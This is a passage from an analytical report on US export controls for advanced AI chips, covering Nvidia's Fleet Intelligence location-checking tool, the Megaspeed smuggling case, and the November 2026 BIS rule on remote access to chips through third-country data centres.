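The second source of pressure was a new export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies.

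The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American company's data centre in Malaysia could therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company's data centre there would have to apply for one and, if it was a neocloud, might also have to run Fleet Intelligence.

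BIS has some reason to trust American companies more, because it can punish them more easily. But nationality is only a rough guide to honesty. In the Supermicro case, for example, prosecutors have charged a co-founder of an American server maker.

The rule gives buyers without an American parent a reason to seek a licence, preferably a quick one. They would like to show BIS that the chips will stay where they are supposed to be, and a location check is an obvious way to try. However, BIS does not mention location checks in its summary of the rule, so applicants can't assume that running Fleet Intelligence will help them.

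### What Huang told Congress

Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, the day after the announcement. He testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of chips being diverted, but before the Senate he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman reports that when Elizabeth Warren challenged him over the earlier statements, he denied lying and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

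The earlier statement looks careless at best, because Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in the same month, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. Huang told Senator Mike Rounds that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where the company had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes.

Nvidia could have suspected this without believing that the chips had gone to China, so it could have made both statements sincerely. But a lack of evidence meant little in May 2025, because Nvidia had no reliable way to see where its chips went after delivery.

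In his written statement, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He also said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone, and offered to share information with the government. The testimony is good evidence that Nvidia has changed its position, but it doesn't show how well the product works. Huang did not say how the tool finds a chip's location, how often it has been wrong or whether it has exposed a smuggler.

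### Who wants a location check

The word "customer" covers several groups with different motives, and few of them would pay for the same thing.

| Group | Documented example | What it gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia | Something to show Congress and BIS; continued sales abroad | Nvidia, which gives the service away |
| Neoclouds | Lambda and IREN, early users | Warnings about faulty GPUs; for foreign companies, continued supply | Nvidia, apart from the user's staff time |
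| Resellers | International Computer Concepts, which would use the tool on one condition | Possibly easier licences for its customers | Nvidia, apart from the cost of installation |
| Customers with rules about where their data may go | Lucid's target market; no named buyer | Evidence that their data stayed in a permitted country | The customer, or the cloud company that wants its business |
| Governments | A government-funded institute that is hosting Lucid's testbed | Independent evidence about the technology | At least partly the public |

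Nvidia gains the most from location checks, because its foreign sales depend on licences and on Congress not banning more of its products. A free monitoring service would easily repay its cost if it protected even a small part of those sales. Nvidia therefore does not need to make money from location checks, which puts companies that do at a disadvantage.

Lambda, an American neocloud, joined the service before the mandate and probably falls outside it. A neocloud earns money only while its chips are working, so the service's fault warnings are valuable even if nobody checks the chips' location. A foreign neocloud can get the same benefit, but it now also risks losing its supply of chips if it declines to join.

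#### A reseller in Malaysia

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the case of the reseller International Computer Concepts, which is based in Northbrook, Illinois, and has set up a hub in Malaysia for its customers in the region. A Malaysian customer would still need a licence even though the company has its headquarters in the US, because the exemption depends on who receives the chips.

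Richard Rudometkin, who runs its global sales, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", though he supported safeguards to weed out bad buyers.

Rudometkin said that if a promise to install Fleet Intelligence would help his company get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". The company is willing to use the tool, but there is no documented use yet. He wanted to know whether it would help him get a licence and did not ask how accurate it was. BIS could create a market very quickly by saying that installing the tool would help applicants get licences.

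BIS could also create a market for a bad product by giving applicants credit for running any location tool. Most would choose the one that was cheapest and easiest to use. Applicants would have a reason to pay for a more secure check only if BIS gave more credit for it.

#### Customers who care about data

A hospital that must keep patient records in the EU wants to know where a particular job ran, whereas an exporter wants to know where a particular chip is. Even with a list of the GPUs in a Frankfurt data centre, the hospital would not know whether the cloud company had sent the records to a machine elsewhere.

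Lucid aims its product at this need, which its attestations of individual workloads fit better than an inventory does. The cloud company also has a motive to cooperate, since it could lose the hospital's business. Lucid's first customers are not publicly known, so it isn't clear whether they are buying proof of location, other evidence about AI workloads, or computing power.

Governments could also be customers. BIS would benefit from an independent network of landmark servers, and a government hoping to verify an AI treaty would benefit from tests like those at Lucid's European site. Public funding makes particular sense for adversarial tests, because a vendor that pays for its own test has little reason to publish a failure.

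### What a free tool leaves for other vendors

Independent vendors that sell location checks to foreign neoclouds now compete with a free product that their customers will have to run anyway.

The cost of the service is not the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for a worldwide network of landmark servers was $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, that would be $125 per chip each year, or $625 over five years, about 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Spread over a million chips, it would be $12.50 per chip each year. But a neocloud that already satisfies Nvidia for free would consider even $12.50 too much unless the second check offered an additional benefit.

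Other vendors could still serve some customers. Fleet Intelligence covers only Nvidia's GPUs, so a company with chips from several designers might want one system for all of them. It also does not use attestations from the H100 and H200, which another vendor could check for owners who need stronger proof. Customers subject to data rules may want evidence about individual jobs, and some buyers may distrust a report from the company that sold the chips.

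The last opening depends heavily on Commerce, which will choose which methods to accept if the Chip Security Act passes in a form like the June 2026 version. It could accept Fleet Intelligence as it is, require signed and timed replies, or require that someone other than the seller run the check. Accepting Fleet Intelligence as it is would leave independent vendors with little of the export-control market, while requiring an outside checker could give them most of it.

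They would still need Nvidia's help in that case, because a secure check needs the chip to sign each timed message quickly. Nvidia could open the signing function to any approved vendor or keep it for its own service. Commerce could therefore protect competition better by requiring chip designers to provide a common signing function than by approving particular products.

### Should a seller check its own customers?

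Nvidia has advantages as an inspector. It writes the firmware, can compare its sales records with the list of enrolled chips, and can refuse further sales. No outside vendor can do all three. Nvidia's inspectors also noticed something wrong at Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list months before the investigation became public.

The problem is that Nvidia loses sales when it wrongly suspects an honest customer, but when it overlooks a smuggler, it has already been paid and suffers only if somebody else finds out. With these incentives, even honest staff who have to decide whether a rack of servers that has stopped reporting is broken or stolen may prefer the explanation that keeps a large customer.

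In a disputed account, the New York Times reported in November 2026 that Commerce investigators were deep into an inquiry into Megaspeed when their work suddenly stopped. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the report. The Taiwanese article *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) adds that, according to press accounts, Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025 and mentioned a senior official.

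The two departments deny that the inquiry stalled. They say the Justice Department took over after the June inspection as a normal step towards a criminal case. Their published timeline is consistent with that account but doesn't establish what happened in August. Within the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

Even if the departments are right, a seller that also controls the evidence has more influence over an investigation than an ordinary witness does. Investigators would depend on Nvidia to keep the records, explain them and point out gaps.

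Under its mandate, Nvidia checks customers it profits from, as banks do when they screen their customers for links to crime and sanctioned countries. Regulators accept this from banks because they can examine a bank's records and fine it for doing the job badly. Nvidia's mandate lacks the same oversight. Nvidia says the tool supports BIS audits, but it has not announced that BIS will automatically receive the raw data or learn when chips stop reporting.

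It would be safer to divide the work between Nvidia and an independent organisation. Nvidia would supply the signing function and a list of the chips it has sold. The independent organisation would run the landmark servers and report failed checks to Nvidia and BIS at the same time. Nvidia could still argue that a customer was innocent, but it could not keep a failed check from BIS.

### Renting a chip instead of smuggling it

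Even a perfect location check would not detect a company getting around the export controls by renting chips over the internet. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, rents its 5,000 Blackwell chips to a company in Beijing this way. A landmark server in Singapore gets a signed reply from every chip within a few milliseconds. The check correctly shows that the chips are where they should be, but the company can still train its model on them.

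A company that rents also avoids the smuggler's markup, the risk of fake or broken hardware and the loss of technical support. If location checks make smuggling harder, some buyers will probably rent instead, so the checks will reduce China's access to computing power by less than they reduce smuggling.

Location checks still have some use despite this objection. An American authority can put pressure on a data centre operator in Malaysia and cut off a customer who rents chips there, but it can do very little about a chip in Shenzhen. Some users, such as military laboratories, may also be unwilling to send their work to a foreign data centre. But a location report cannot show that the US government would have allowed a chip's user to buy it.

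#### What the November rule restricts

The November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, not only in the five countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

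Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

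The 5,000 Blackwell chips in Johor would far exceed it. An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between two buildings that work as one system, because it adds up the power of linked data centres. But a Chinese company might still rent 500 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be inconvenient for training one large model, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly, but it would suit many smaller jobs.

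The rule also covers a data centre that finds Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt.

#### Why the rule is only a partial answer

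To apply the rule, someone has to know who the tenant is. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A Chinese company could respond by renting through a shell company, just as smugglers use shell companies to buy chips. Renting this way might be easier than smuggling, since the shell company would need no warehouse, freight or dummy servers.

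Location products do little to identify who is using the chips. Fleet Intelligence can show how heavily a GPU is working, but not for whom. Lucid's testbed should be able to detect some differences between the jobs an operator declares and the work its chips do, but a correctly declared training job could still belong to a hidden Chinese customer. To identify that customer, auditors would need contracts, payment records and login data, some of which the customer could falsify.

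The rule's legal basis may also be weaker than that of the older controls on physical exports. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide, but it supports legislation to give the rule "statutory authorization". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

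If the rule works, it could make location checks more valuable. Chinese companies that could no longer rent large numbers of chips abroad would have a stronger reason to buy smuggled ones, and smugglers could charge more for them. BIS would then need a way to notice when chips left the data centres where those companies used to rent them.
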